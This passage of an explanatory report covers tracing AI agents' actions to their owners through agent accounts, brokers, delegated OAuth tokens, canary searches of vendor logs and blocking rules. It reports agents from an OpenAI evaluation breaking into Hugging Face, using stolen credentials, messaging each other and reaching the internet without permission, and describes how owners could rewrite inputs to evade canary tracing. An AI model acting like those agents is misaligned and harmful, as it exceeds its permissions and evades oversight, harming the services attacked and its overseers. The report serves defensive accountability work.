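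Giving each agent its own account takes some upkeep. A1's new files belong to `ana-a1`, so Ana needs access through a shared group. The login UID is also that of `ana-a1`, so the administrator has to record that this account belongs to Ana. Without that record, the agent's actions again can't be linked to an owner. The administrator also shouldn't reuse an old agent's UID for a new agent, because old log entries would then seem to refer to the new agent.

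In a preview of Windows 11 that Microsoft released in late 2025, agents run under standard accounts separate from the user's. The feature stays off until an administrator enables it. Separate accounts let Windows control which of the user's folders an agent can open and distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

For logins to `deploy`, the administrator can replace the shared key with a short-lived SSH certificate for each session. The wrapper creates a key pair for A1 and signs the public half with a certificate key that no agent can read:

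```
ssh-keygen -s deploy_ca -I ana/agent-A1 -z 118 -n deploy \
  -V +1h session_key.pub
```

The certificate gives access only to `deploy` and expires after an hour. When A1 logs in, the SSH server records the identifier `ana/agent-A1` and serial number 118 with the connection, so the investigator doesn't need to match clients to ports. The administrator must also remove the old shared key from the server, or an agent can still use it. Expiry prevents new logins but doesn't close open connections, so the wrapper should close them when the session ends.

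NIST points out that organisations often give short-lived agents credentials that last much longer than the agents. If A1's token still works a week after A1 has stopped, any later use of the token can't be A1's, but the log would still contain A1's identifier.

### A broker that holds the secret

A broker keeps a credential outside the sandbox and uses it at an agent's request, as Microsoft's placeholder proxy and OpenShell do. The main advantage for attribution is that the broker can record which session made each request before using the shared credential.

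Claude Cowork attributes actions partly through tokens issued for each session. The user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain, and the virtual machine receives a token with reduced permissions that can be revoked without revoking the user's own access. The proxy that checks this token runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other client's. Information about a request's origin can be lost at the first network connection, so it is best recorded close to the agent.

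A broker can lose that information too. If it accepts requests from every process that runs as `ana`, A1 and A2 share the broker as they shared the key. On the build server, the broker should log the caller's session, which it can look up through the kernel. The release service would still receive only the broker's credential, so the two logs need a common request number. Otherwise, an investigator who finds two requests at 14:03 has to guess which one caused the deletion.

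*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes making a trusted broker part of an operating system for agents. The system runs on top of the Linux kernel. A local service creates a key pair for each agent but never gives it the private key, so the agent has to ask the service to sign anything. A remote registry signs an identity card that ties the key to the agent's developer, code, operator and the environment it runs in.

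The service also controls delegation. When two agents cooperate, it gives them a session token limited to permissions that both have:

S<sub>session</sub> ⊆ S<sub>A</sub> ∩ S<sub>B</sub>

S<sub>A</sub> and S<sub>B</sub> are the largest sets of permissions the two agents may have. If A1 may add releases and read test reports, and B1 may read test reports and send email, their session can at most read test reports. If A1 starts a sub-agent, the service gives it fewer permissions than A1 has and an identity card that expires no later than A1's. Revoking A1's card also revokes the sub-agent's.

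The service signs a record of each agent's actions with that agent's key. An investigator could check the signature on the record of the 14:03 deletion and find A1's card, which identifies the operator. A2 could not forge A1's signature by copying a file, because neither agent ever has A1's key.

Zou and colleagues call this identity "non-repudiable", meaning that its holder could not plausibly deny an action. That claim is too strong in Ana's case, because the signature proves only that the service signed a record for the process it had identified as A1. Whoever controls the service could make it sign a false record, and a planted instruction could make A1 request a valid signature. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the design also requires that agents have no other route to the same tools. If a copy of the `deploy` key remains in Ana's home directory, A1 can delete the release without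 using the service.

The paper supports its design with a security analysis and comparisons with other systems rather than measurements, so the design's overhead and reliability are still open questions. Part of the idea is already reaching products. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that combines OpenShell with optional hardware monitoring of agents' identity and access.

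### Tokens that contain both user and agent

If A1 sends the release service a token that contains only Ana's name, the service can't distinguish A1 from Ana. If the token contains only A1's name, the service needs another record to find out whom A1 is working for. OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, has an extension that can put both names in one token. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it in 2020 as RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. On the build server it could work like this:

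1. Ana logs in to the company's login server, and a broker outside A1's sandbox keeps her token.
2. When the wrapper starts A1, the broker obtains a separate token that identifies the session.
3. When A1 wants to publish, the broker sends both tokens to the login server, with Ana's as the subject token and A1's as the actor token.
4. The login server checks whether A1 may act for Ana and issues a new token for the release service.
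5. The release service checks the new token's signature, intended recipient, expiry and permissions, and logs both names with the action.

The new token's contents could be:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://releases.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-A1" },
  "scope": "release:add",
  "jti": "c41f",
  "exp": 1796479800
}
```

The outer `sub` identifies the user, `act` identifies the agent, and `jti` identifies this token. The `scope` field allows A1 only to add a release, so an attempt to delete one would fail, and the service could log the attempt under the names of both the user and the agent.

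The broker makes the token exchange because a harness holding Ana's token could skip it and act as Ana. The login server should also refuse exchange requests without an actor token. RFC 8693 permits such requests, but the resulting token may identify only Ana, which the standard calls impersonation.

A delegated token shows that the login server allowed A1 to act for Ana, but it doesn't prove that she asked for this action. Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension that NIST mentions, can make the permission more specific and could limit A1 to adding release 42. If Ana approves that exact request, the record is much better evidence of her intention than a general permission to publish.

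Tokens become harder to interpret when agents delegate to other agents. If A1 starts a sub-agent, the token's `act` field can name the sub-agent, with A1 nested inside that entry. An investigator could read the whole chain, but RFC 8693 treats the nested names as information only, and services are meant to decide access from the user and the current agent alone. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, therefore considers one step of delegation workable but longer chains an unsolved problem.

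A shared release agent needs a new token for each request, with Ana in the `sub` field for her tasks and Ben for his. This closes the gap that Reid and colleagues describe for agents with several users. But Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* identifies a harder case, in which one agent acts for several people within a single task. If Ana and Ben each ask for a change and the agent publishes both in release 42, a token that names only one of them is an incomplete record. The service would have to log both requests separately.

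### Where the standards stand

Reid and colleagues say that mature standards can already close the three gaps between an agent and its owner. This is largely right for one company with its own login server. OAuth token exchange can record both the user and the agent, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs short-lived identities, can provide the agent's own credential. Standards are less settled for longer chains of delegation and for agents that move between companies.

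NIST began a project on the subject in February 2026 with a discussion paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Its open questions included what information an agent's identity must contain and whether that identity should last for one task or stay fixed. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of an Identiverse conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

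In November 2026, NIST was still asking for comments on the project. The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the February paper used "AI". It offers a summary of the responses and describes a practical demonstration as a possibility. In October, Booth (2026) continued the agency's series of articles on the subject with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. But NIST has finished its general advice on protecting tokens from theft and misuse, which it announced in September (NIST, 2026), so administrators can apply that now.

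The IETF is also still working on the parts that matter most for agents. Its Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) group deals with how programs identify themselves across systems. OAuth drafts cover carrying a user's login from one application to another and passing the details of a request along a chain of services. At the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, a new session discussed agent delegation and traceability. It was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to explore a topic before deciding whether to form a working group. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that much of the discussion concerned old problems that happen faster and at a larger scale with agents.

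### Whether an agent should have its own identity

Reid et al. and NIST want agents to have their own identities, linked to the people who operate them. The administrator can then give A1 fewer permissions than Ana has and withdraw them without locking her out. The log also separates her actions from A1's. NIST adds that an agent running under a local user's account can impersonate that user, which weakens any later claim that the user must have performed an action.

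Acting as the user has practical advantages. A1 can work on Ana's files without new accounts or changes to their permissions, and it can use services that recognise only people. It also can't exceed Ana's access. An agent with a separate identity might have permissions that Ana lacks, and she could use it to do something the administrator has forbidden her. To prevent this, a service should allow an action only if both Ana and A1 have permission for it.

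Separate identities can also expose more about people. If A1 presents the same identifier to every service, those services could combine their records to learn what Ana does across them. An identifier that changes with each session reduces this tracking, provided the company keeps a private record that links it to Ana. Flanagan asks why we want to identify agents and what identifying them means for the people they act for.

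Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that knowing who is asking doesn't tell a service whether to allow the request. The objection is right about access decisions. A1 could present a valid token and still ask to delete the wrong release, so the service also needs rules about deletion. The objection is weaker as an argument against agent identities, because anyone investigating a deletion needs to know who requested it.

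Anthropic expects a blend of the two approaches, and a delegated token is one form of that. On the build server, the choice can depend on the task. While A1 edits files in Ana's project, it can run under her account if the wrapper gives its session separate markers. When A1 publishes, the token should contain both its identity and Ana's, because other people depend on the result and the release service may not have access to those markers.

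## Tracing an agent that presents no identity

Session certificates, separate accounts and delegated tokens help an investigator only if the agent's owner has set them up. Suppose the private key for `deploy` has leaked, and the login before the 14:03 deletion came from a rented cloud server. The administrator's logs contain the account, the key's fingerprint and the server's address, none of which identifies a person. But if a language model chose the `rm` command, the company that hosts the model probably has a record of the session and of the customer who paid for it.

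### Two halves of the evidence

A model's vendor, the company that runs it and sells access to it, receives every prompt and tool result that a harness sends to the model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why this record is hard to use. The affected service has evidence of the agent's actions, the accounts it used and its network traffic, but none of it points to a particular vendor or session. The vendor can link each model call to a session and an account, but it doesn't see where the agent's commands run. For example, a command to delete an old release looks like routine maintenance, so the vendor has no reason to suspect that the server belongs to someone else.

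Human intruders cause the same difficulty. Investigators can follow a trail from the cloud company to its customer and then to payment records, often with a court order at each step. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for a single case but worry about volume, because one owner can run many agents at once and each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

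In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence about an intrusion for several days before they compared it. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. The company then used its own agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but did not know which model was behind it.

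OpenAI's technical report covers the next five days:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual use of credentials on OpenAI's systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face about them |
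| 20 July | Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the host name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the agents' activity on OpenAI's systems, which set off the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had detected the intrusion into its own systems at least three days earlier.

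Attribution was delayed partly because the agents worked through short-lived sandboxes and public services, so the source of a connection revealed little about who was behind it. Hugging Face also had no standard way to ask vendors whether one of their sessions matched the activity it had seen.

OpenAI had earlier warnings but did not connect them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who led the response to a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the messages or understand their significance. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring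 of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made this estimate after studying the incident, so the monitoring may work less well against an unfamiliar kind of attack.

The credentials connected the two investigations because both companies had the same distinctive strings. OpenAI found the strings only because the agents had also attacked its systems, which prompted a search of the stored files. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems after 13 July, the match might have come much later.

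Even then, the companies had identified the agents' owner but not the individual agents. Forlini reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found about 1,200 agents on the message board the agents had improvised, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI was both vendor and owner in this case, so nobody had to trace a customer's account.

### How a canary search works

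Chocron and colleagues propose creating such a match on purpose with a canary. This is distinctive content placed where an agent will read it, so that the vendor can later find it in its own logs. People in computer security have long used the term for planted material that reveals who has touched it.

Their protocol involves an agent, its owner, the vendor, a victim and an authority. The victim reports the harm to the authority, which might be a police unit or a platform's abuse team, and only the authority may send search requests to vendors. The protocol needs no help from the agent or its owner, but it depends on four assumptions:

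- The vendor keeps each call's input, output, time, session and account for some period.
- The vendor answers authorised requests honestly and doesn't tell the owner about them.
- The authority can place content where the agent will read it.
- The authority can tell, to within a short interval, when the agent read it.

Suppose the administrator expects the intruder to return. He reports the deletion to a police unit and connects the leaked key to a decoy server that contains only invented releases. The search could then go as follows:

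1. The police generate a random file name, such as `restore-9c41e7d05b.txt`, and the administrator adds a file with that name to the decoy's release directory.
2. At 02:16 the next night, someone logs in with the leaked key and lists the directory. The decoy records the time. If an agent is at work, its harness sends the listing to the model, including the file name.
3. The police send the file name and a window of a few minutes around 02:16 to each vendor that takes part.
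4. Each vendor searches the model inputs of all sessions active in that window.
5. A vendor that finds the name identifies the session and account. It can warn the customer or suspend the account, or give the details to the police through the proper legal process.

If an agent runs a chatbot or answers a phone line, police can contact it at a time they choose. Otherwise they have to predict where it will go next, for instance from the order in which it has been visiting a company's servers. A wrong prediction produces no match, but it doesn't implicate anyone else.

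The 14:03 deletion itself might be traceable without a planted file. Chocron and colleagues count any sufficiently long piece of the agent's input as a canary if it is unique within the window. If the agent listed release 41 before deleting it, the 400 file names went to its model, and the administrator can recover those names from a backup. This would work less well for a public release, since other people's agents might have read the same names in the same minutes.

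### Canaries for owners who rewrite the input

An owner who wants to avoid detection can put a program between the outside world and the model. If this program replaces every random-looking string, the filename `restore-9c41e7d05b.txt` never reaches the vendor. This can also happen unintentionally, for example when a voice agent's speech recognition transcribes a reference code incorrectly.

For such cases the protocol uses canaries based on meaning, style or structure. A page on the decoy could be in Spanish, belong to a charity, advertise travel and include a photo gallery. Rewording the page doesn't remove these traits. Each is common, so the vendor looks for a combination of them.

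The authority starts with a list of n possible traits and secretly draws k of them at random. This secret set is K. A classifier at the vendor estimates which traits each session contains. If F is the set it finds, the session matches when

|F ∩ K| ≥ m

The session must contain at least m of the k secret traits. Setting m below k lets a session pass the test even if rewriting removes some traits or the classifier misses them.

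The owner may know every trait on the list but not which ones the authority will draw. Suppose there are 30 traits, the authority draws five, and a match requires three. To be certain of escaping a match, the owner would have to suppress 28 of the 30. Suppressing a fixed half of the list would succeed only half the time. These figures assume that the owner picks traits without looking at the content. A language model that reads each page and changes the traits it finds there can do much better.

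The authority therefore chooses traits that the agent needs for its task, so that removing them also makes the agent less useful. It also chooses traits that occur about equally often in ordinary content, because the owner could discard everything that contained a rare trait and lose little. Chocron and colleagues used 500 ordinary items to estimate how common each candidate trait was, then dropped the rarest and the most common.

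### How many innocent sessions match by chance

A random file name as long as the one on the decoy is very unlikely to appear in an unrelated session. Common traits will sometimes coincide. If N sessions are active in the window, each trait is present in a session with probability p, and the traits are independent, the expected number of sessions that contain all k traits by chance is

N × pᵏ

If an unrelated session has a probability p = 0.05 of matching each trait independently, a search of a million sessions on four traits returns 1,000,000 × 0.05⁴ = 6.25 false matches on average. A search on six traits returns about 0.016, or one false match in every 64 searches.

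Those figures are for a search that requires all six traits. If the vendor accepts any four of the six, the expected number rises from 0.016 to about 86.

Dependence between traits can matter even more. Travel sites often have photo galleries, so a page with one of these traits is more likely to have the other. The correct estimate is N times the probability that all the traits occur together, and that probability can be far higher than pᵏ. Suppose the first of six traits has a probability of 0.05, and each further trait has a probability of 0.5 given the earlier ones. The expected number of false matches is then 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.5⁵, or about 1,560. If the six traits always appeared together, it would be 50,000, and adding more such traits would not reduce it. Traits that tend not to occur together would produce fewer false matches than N × pᵏ, but a page that combined them might seem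 odd to an agent.

Chocron and colleagues measure false matches directly instead of assuming that traits are independent. They point out that how often traits occur together cannot be worked out from the frequency of each trait. Their results suggest strong dependence. In one experiment, an average of 6.3 of the 28 trait detectors (22.5%) responded to an unmarked session. If the detectors were independent, a given set of seven would all respond in about 0.003% of unmarked sessions. The measured rate was 1.8%, roughly 600 times as high. The sample was only 150 sessions on 15 websites, so a few pages with many traits could account for much of the difference. An authority should still rely on measured rates rather than the independence formula.

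### Tests in three settings

The communication test used about 200,000 synthetic conversations between a person and an agent. The web test added traits to real pages from a public web archive and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked pages. In the cyber test, an agent tried to solve 15 security puzzles on websites built for the test.

Exact-text canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody filtered the input. The search found every reference code in the conversations and every random identifier in the puzzles. On web pages, the main uncertainty was whether the text reached the model. When a language model first extracted the page's content, the eight most successful visible placements still got through more than 60% of the time.

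The placement of tracking codes mattered more when a filter was removing them. In the puzzles, 90% of codes in file names survived a general privacy filter, compared with 24% of those in the page's hidden metadata. A file name is therefore a sensible place for the decoy's tracking code, since an agent needs the name to open the file.

For meaning-based canaries, Chocron and colleagues tested two kinds of rewriting. A generic rewriter rephrased everything. A targeted rewriter knew the full list of traits and changed any it found into a different one. These are the results with five secret traits:

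| Setting | Traits needed | Found without rewriting | Found after generic rewriting | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Communication | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Cyber | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Generic rewriting had little effect except in conversations. Targeted rewriting hid most conversations but few web pages, probably because a page's headings, menus and text all indicate its purpose, while a trait may appear only once in a chat message.

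The false-match rates are too high for a large vendor. A rate of 10.6% would produce 106,000 innocent candidates among a million sessions. Stricter settings reduce the number, but in conversations and on web pages they also miss more agents:

| Setting | Traits needed | Found without rewriting | False matches | False matches per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 2,000 |
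| Web | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 2,300 |
| Cyber | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.80% | 18,000 |

A list of 2,000 candidates might help a vendor that already suspects a few accounts, but it cannot justify suspending anyone. Narrowing the window reduces the number of false matches proportionally. If only 1,000 sessions were active, the communication setting would produce about two. The authority could also mark the agent's input a second time, using newly drawn traits, and look for accounts that match both times. Large accounts with many sessions would still match more often than small ones.

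The detection rates may be somewhat too high. In the web and cyber tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, so the classifier had more text in which to find traits. Chocron and colleagues did not repeat the tests with examples of equal length.

### What evasion costs the owner

The argument for meaning-based canaries depends on rewriting harming the owner's operation, and the evidence that it does is mixed. In conversations marked with nine traits, targeted rewriting doubled the length of messages and removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. A scam agent that loses this much of what its victims tell it will make mistakes. In the cyber test, the share of puzzles solved fell from 39% to 17% with six traits and from 31% to 9% with seven.

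With five traits, however, the agent solved slightly more puzzles after targeted rewriting than without it. This is probably chance, since there were only 28 sessions, but it shows how uncertain the other figures are. Adding the traits also affected the agent before any rewriting. Its solve rate was 46% on unmarked puzzles and ranged from 21% to 50% on marked ones.

Small models did the rewriting in the communication and cyber tests. A stronger model might remove the traits while preserving more of the useful content. The owner would have to run that model privately, because a hosted model would leave the original text, including the canary, in its vendor's logs.

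An owner who knows k and m can also drop every session that contains at least m traits from the full list. This prevents all matches, but at the strict settings above the owner would have to discard 84.0% of unmarked conversations, 45.9% of unmarked web pages and 42.7% of unmarked puzzle sessions. A scammer who needs replies from victims could hardly accept those losses, though an intruder with thousands of servers to choose from might.

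### The cost of searching

The vendor searches only the sessions in the window, so the search time depends on how many sessions were active then, not on the size of the whole log. Chocron and colleagues timed exact-text search on collections of 2,000 to 13,000 web documents and found that the time grew in proportion to the number of documents. Searching tokens, the units in which a model processes text, was about twice as fast as searching characters.

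A million sessions would be about 77 times their largest collection, but a vendor can divide the work among many machines. Searching for traits takes more computation because a classifier has to process every session. The vendor can reduce this by reusing the model's internal activations, if it has kept them long enough.

### Limits of a canary search

A match proves only that a session's model received the canary. If the administrator pastes the decoy's directory listing into an assistant and asks what happened, his own session will match. Hugging Face's investigators first sent attack data to hosted models, which refused to analyse it, so a search over a wide time window might have returned their sessions. The vendor should therefore check that the session also issued the commands that the affected service recorded. Even then, the account may belong to someone whose API key was stolen.

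The search cannot find an agent whose owner runs the model privately. Chocron and colleagues leave this case out of scope and argue that most owners prefer hosted models because they are stronger and need less work. That is plausible for careless owners and many criminals. But a well-equipped intruder could run an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 to complete its analysis after the hosted models refused.

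Every vendor that might host the model also has to cooperate. If the police ask four vendors and the agent uses a fifth, the search will miss it. Some companies resell access to other vendors' models, so a match may lead only to the reseller's account, and the police would then have to ask the reseller for its customer's identity. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have had to search its internal evaluations too, since no outside customer was involved.

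The protocol depends on vendors' logs but doesn't ensure that vendors keep them. Some business customers have agreements that the vendor won't store their prompts, and a vendor may discard other logs after a few weeks. If the administrator discovers the deletion a month late, the record of the matching session may no longer exist. Requiring vendors to keep all prompts for longer would make tracing easier but would also expose more private conversations to theft and to searches for other purposes.

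Even with short retention there is a privacy risk, because each search covers everyone who was active in the window, although the vendor returns only matching sessions. Someone could also misuse the protocol to identify people who have harmed nobody. A company could put a different code in each copy of an internal document and ask the vendor which account had a model summarise a leaked copy. A government could do the same with a banned pamphlet.

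Chocron and colleagues propose that vendors authenticate the authority making a request, limit the number of requests, record each one, and review it before acting. These safeguards depend on who counts as an authority, because a vendor that serves many countries will receive police requests that it should refuse.

### Identifying agents in advance

A canary search begins after an agent has caused concern. In other schemes, the owner makes the agent traceable beforehand. These schemes differ mainly in what they reveal to the services the agent visits.

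An agent ID identifies a particular agent and often comes with details such as which model the agent uses and where to report problems. If A1 sends an outside package site too many requests, the site can block or report A1's ID without blocking A2. B1 could copy A1's ID, so the site needs a way to check it, such as a signature.

Identity binding links an agent to the person or organisation answerable for it. The link need not be public. A registry could check Ana's identity and issue A1 a credential that shows only a number. The package site could confirm that A1 has a registered owner, and the registry would reveal the name only after an authorised request. Vehicle number plates work similarly, since anyone can read a plate but not everyone can look up the keeper. However, the registry would be an attractive target for thieves, and whoever runs it could decide who may operate an agent.

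HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard published in 2024 as RFC 9421, describes how to sign web requests so that a service can check which key was used. The sender signs chosen parts of the request, such as the host, the path and the time, with a private key. The service can get the matching public key from the sender's website and check the signature. An intruder can easily copy the program name in a request, but cannot produce a valid signature without the private key. The signature identifies the key's holder, which may be Ana's company or the vendor rather than Ana.

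| Scheme | What the service receives | How someone finds the owner | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | An identifier, perhaps with a description | From the description or the issuer | The agent omits the ID or copies another |
| Private identity binding | Proof that an owner is registered | By asking the registry | The owner never registered, or the registry refuses |
| Signed web request | A signature that it can check | By asking the key's holder | The agent doesn't sign, or someone steals the key |
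| Canary search | Nothing in advance | By asking vendors to search their logs | The model is private, or the logs are gone |

The advance schemes work well together. The broker on the build server could sign A1's web requests with the company's key and include a session number. A package site with a complaint could identify the company from the signature, and the administrator could use the session number to find A1 and Ana in the broker's log. Ana's name would not leave the company unless someone there decided to disclose it.

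These schemes are easy for honest owners to use and would quickly resolve many accidents. They would have done little about the agents at Hugging Face, which used other people's credentials and had no reason to sign anything. Identification is effective against such agents only if a service refuses agents that lack it. A public website cannot easily do this because it often cannot distinguish an unsigned agent from a person using a browser.

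The administrator of a build server can be stricter and accept only session certificates for `deploy`, since every legitimate login to that account comes from a known person or agent. A login with the leaked key would then fail, which would prevent the 14:03 deletion. The log would show the rejected key and the address of a rented server, but not whose agent tried to use the key.

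## Accountability when an action is blocked before its author is known

Suppose the shared `deploy` key has leaked and the administrator has not yet replaced it with session certificates. He has, however, assigned the account to a restricted SELinux domain, `publish_t`, which may add releases but not remove them. At 14:03 a process logged in as `deploy` runs `rm -r /srv/releases/41`, and the kernel refuses. The log contains these invented and shortened records:

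```
14:03:07 AVC      denied { remove_name } pid=6132 comm="rm" name="app.js"
                  scontext=deploy_u:deploy_r:publish_t:s0
                  tcontext=system_u:object_r:release_t:s0 tclass=dir
         SYSCALL  syscall=263 success=no exit=-13 ppid=6131 pid=6132
                  auid=990 uid=990 ses=80 comm="rm"
```

Release 41 is safe, but the administrator doesn't know whether the process belonged to Ana's agent, Ben's agent or a stranger's. The kernel compared two labels, `publish_t` and `release_t`, and neither depends on whose process it was.

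### What a refusal proves

The records prove that process 6132 tried to remove a file from a release directory at 14:03:07, and that no rule allowed it. SELinux logs the types involved but not the reason for the policy, so an investigator also needs a copy of the policy in force at the time.

Records of denied deletions, like those of successful ones, don't prove intent, an instruction or an owner. The number of denials is also a poor guide to intent, because `rm` moves on to the next file when it fails to delete one. A single mistaken command can therefore produce 400 denials in a second and look like an attack.

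Blocking an action can also leave investigators with less evidence. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their two investigations through stolen credentials. If the theft had been blocked, there would have been no stolen credentials to match.

### Why blocking first is often right

A deletion takes milliseconds, while finding an agent's owner can take days. Any identity the process presents in the meantime may be copied or stolen.

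The two possible mistakes also differ in cost. Suppose a wrongly refused deletion costs Ben 15 minutes while he finds the administrator, and a wrongly permitted one costs the team eight hours of rebuilding. If q is the share of attempts that are harmful, refusing them all is cheaper when

8q > 0.25 × (1 − q)

This is true once q exceeds about 3%, so the rule can be worth having even if 96 of every 100 attempts are legitimate.

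Blocking an action before its author is known can cause harm when the action is urgent. If release 41 contains a customer's password and B1 is trying to remove it, the password stays online for as long as the system blocks the removal. Blocking first also doesn't work where permission depends on the person. If the administrator may delete releases and Ana may not, the system has to identify the requester before it can decide.

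### Which parts of accountability need an owner

After an incident, people usually expect the same person to stop the harm, explain it, repair it and bear a sanction. When the owner is unknown, the administrator can do some of this alone:

| Task | What the administrator can do | What he lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Rely on the rule, which has already worked | Nothing |
| Explaining | Explain why the kernel refused | The request and the text that led to the attempt |
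| Repairing | Restore files, replace the key, correct the policy | Someone to pay for the work |
| Sanctioning | End the session and cancel its credential | A penalty that matters to the owner |

Something may still need repair even though the kernel blocked the deletion. The kernel checks each system call separately, so it can allow the first two steps of a script and block the third. If the script stopped the website before trying to delete the release, the website is now down and the release is still there.

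Sanctioning is the most disputed of the four, because some researchers argue that it doesn't require an identity at all.

### Punishment without identification

Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright (2011), in *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability*, call an entity accountable for obeying a policy if, whenever it violates the policy, there is some chance that it is or could be punished. Punishment means that the violator ends up worse off than it would have been without the violation, which can happen without anyone learning who the violator is.

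Their example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The policy is that everyone should bid what the item is worth to them. Suppose it is worth 100 to one bidder. If she bids 120 and her rival bids 110, she wins, pays 110 and loses 10. If she bids 80 and her rival bids 90, she misses an item she could have had for 90. A false bid never does better than an honest one and sometimes does worse, so the bidder can expect to lose by it even though the auctioneer doesn't know that she, or anyone, broke the policy.

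Feigenbaum and colleagues call this automatic punishment. It occurs when

E[u | violation] < E[u | no violation]

where u is the violator's utility, a measure of how well things turn out for it, and E is the expected value. In mediated punishment, a later event imposes the loss, and the fact of the violation must have caused that event. A power cut that happens to end the agent's session a second after the refusal doesn't count, because that is only bad luck.

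On the build server, a refusal alone barely meets this definition, because the program receives an error, loses almost nothing and can try something else. The administrator could increase the penalty by having a monitor end the session after any attempt to delete a release. This would be mediated punishment without identification, because if the session was A1's, Ana would lose her unfinished work before anyone knew that it was hers.

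The argument is sound, but it covers only part of what people want from accountability. Ending the session doesn't explain the attempt or pay for repairs. Feigenbaum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate notion. They acknowledge that the word "accountability" suggests having to answer for one's actions, and they would accept "deterrability" as a name for their broader concept.

### The problem of cheap new identities

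A penalty on a session or a name has little effect if the owner can get another one for free. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem on the early internet in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. They describe a woman who told false stories of illness in an online support group and, after its members found her out, did the same in other groups.

In their model, strangers meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each. Someone who cheats a cooperator gets 2 and leaves the other with −1, and two cheaters get 0. If names are permanent, players can refuse to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round, and this threat keeps almost everyone honest. But a cheater can return as a newcomer if players can change names freely.

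Cooperation can still survive if newcomers "pay their dues", which means that established players sometimes cheat them and they have to put up with it. Starting again under a new name then costs something. Honest newcomers pay too, so the average score per round falls from 1 to about

1 − α / (2 − α)

where α is the share of players who leave in each round. If 10% leave, the average is about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better.

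That loss looks small, but their proof covers only groups in which fewer than 30% leave each round. Many agent sessions last for a single task. If a server restricted every new session's permissions until it had built up a good record, hardly any would last long enough to earn more. The record therefore has to belong to something that persists, such as Ana's account. With the wrapper in place, A1 can't escape a bad record by restarting, because each new session has Ana's login UID. An intruder with a leaked key isn't tied to a lasting identity in this way and can return from another rented server.

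An entry fee is another remedy, but one fee rarely suits everyone. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which some players feel the loss of money a hundred times as much as others, so a fee high enough to keep the wealthy honest shuts out the poor. A public package site might face the same problem if it required a deposit that a criminal group could easily pay but a student couldn't afford.

They prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once in a given community. A trusted intermediary checks who the person is and signs the identifier without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. If the community bans that identifier, the person can't get another, and neither the community nor the intermediary knows who the banned person is. Ford and Strauss (2008) likewise blame most failures of accountability online on disposable identities rather than on anonymity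 itself. They propose issuing one pseudonym per person at in-person gatherings.

This largely answers the objection to punishment without identification, as long as the identifier is tied to the owner. If Ana could get a separate identifier for each agent, she could replace a banned agent as easily as before.

### The deterrence sum

Suppose that a successful attack is worth 100 to an agent's owner, and that there is a 0.2 chance of a sanction. An owner who weighs costs against gains will hold back only if the expected sanction exceeds the gain:

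0.2 × S > 100, so S > 500

If the sanction applies only to the agent, and the owner can replace the agent for 2, the owner can lose only about 2, and the expected loss is 0.4. Even if the administrator caught and shut down the agent every time, an owner whose agent succeeded would still have a net gain of 98.

Prevention has to make up the difference. If controls block a share b of attempts, the expected gain falls to 100 × (1 − b). Assuming that the chance of a sanction is the same for blocked and successful attempts, these are the shares that the controls would have to block:

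| Who bears the sanction | Size | Chance | Expected loss | Share to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | More than 99.6% |
| The agent | 2 | 1 | 2 | More than 98% |
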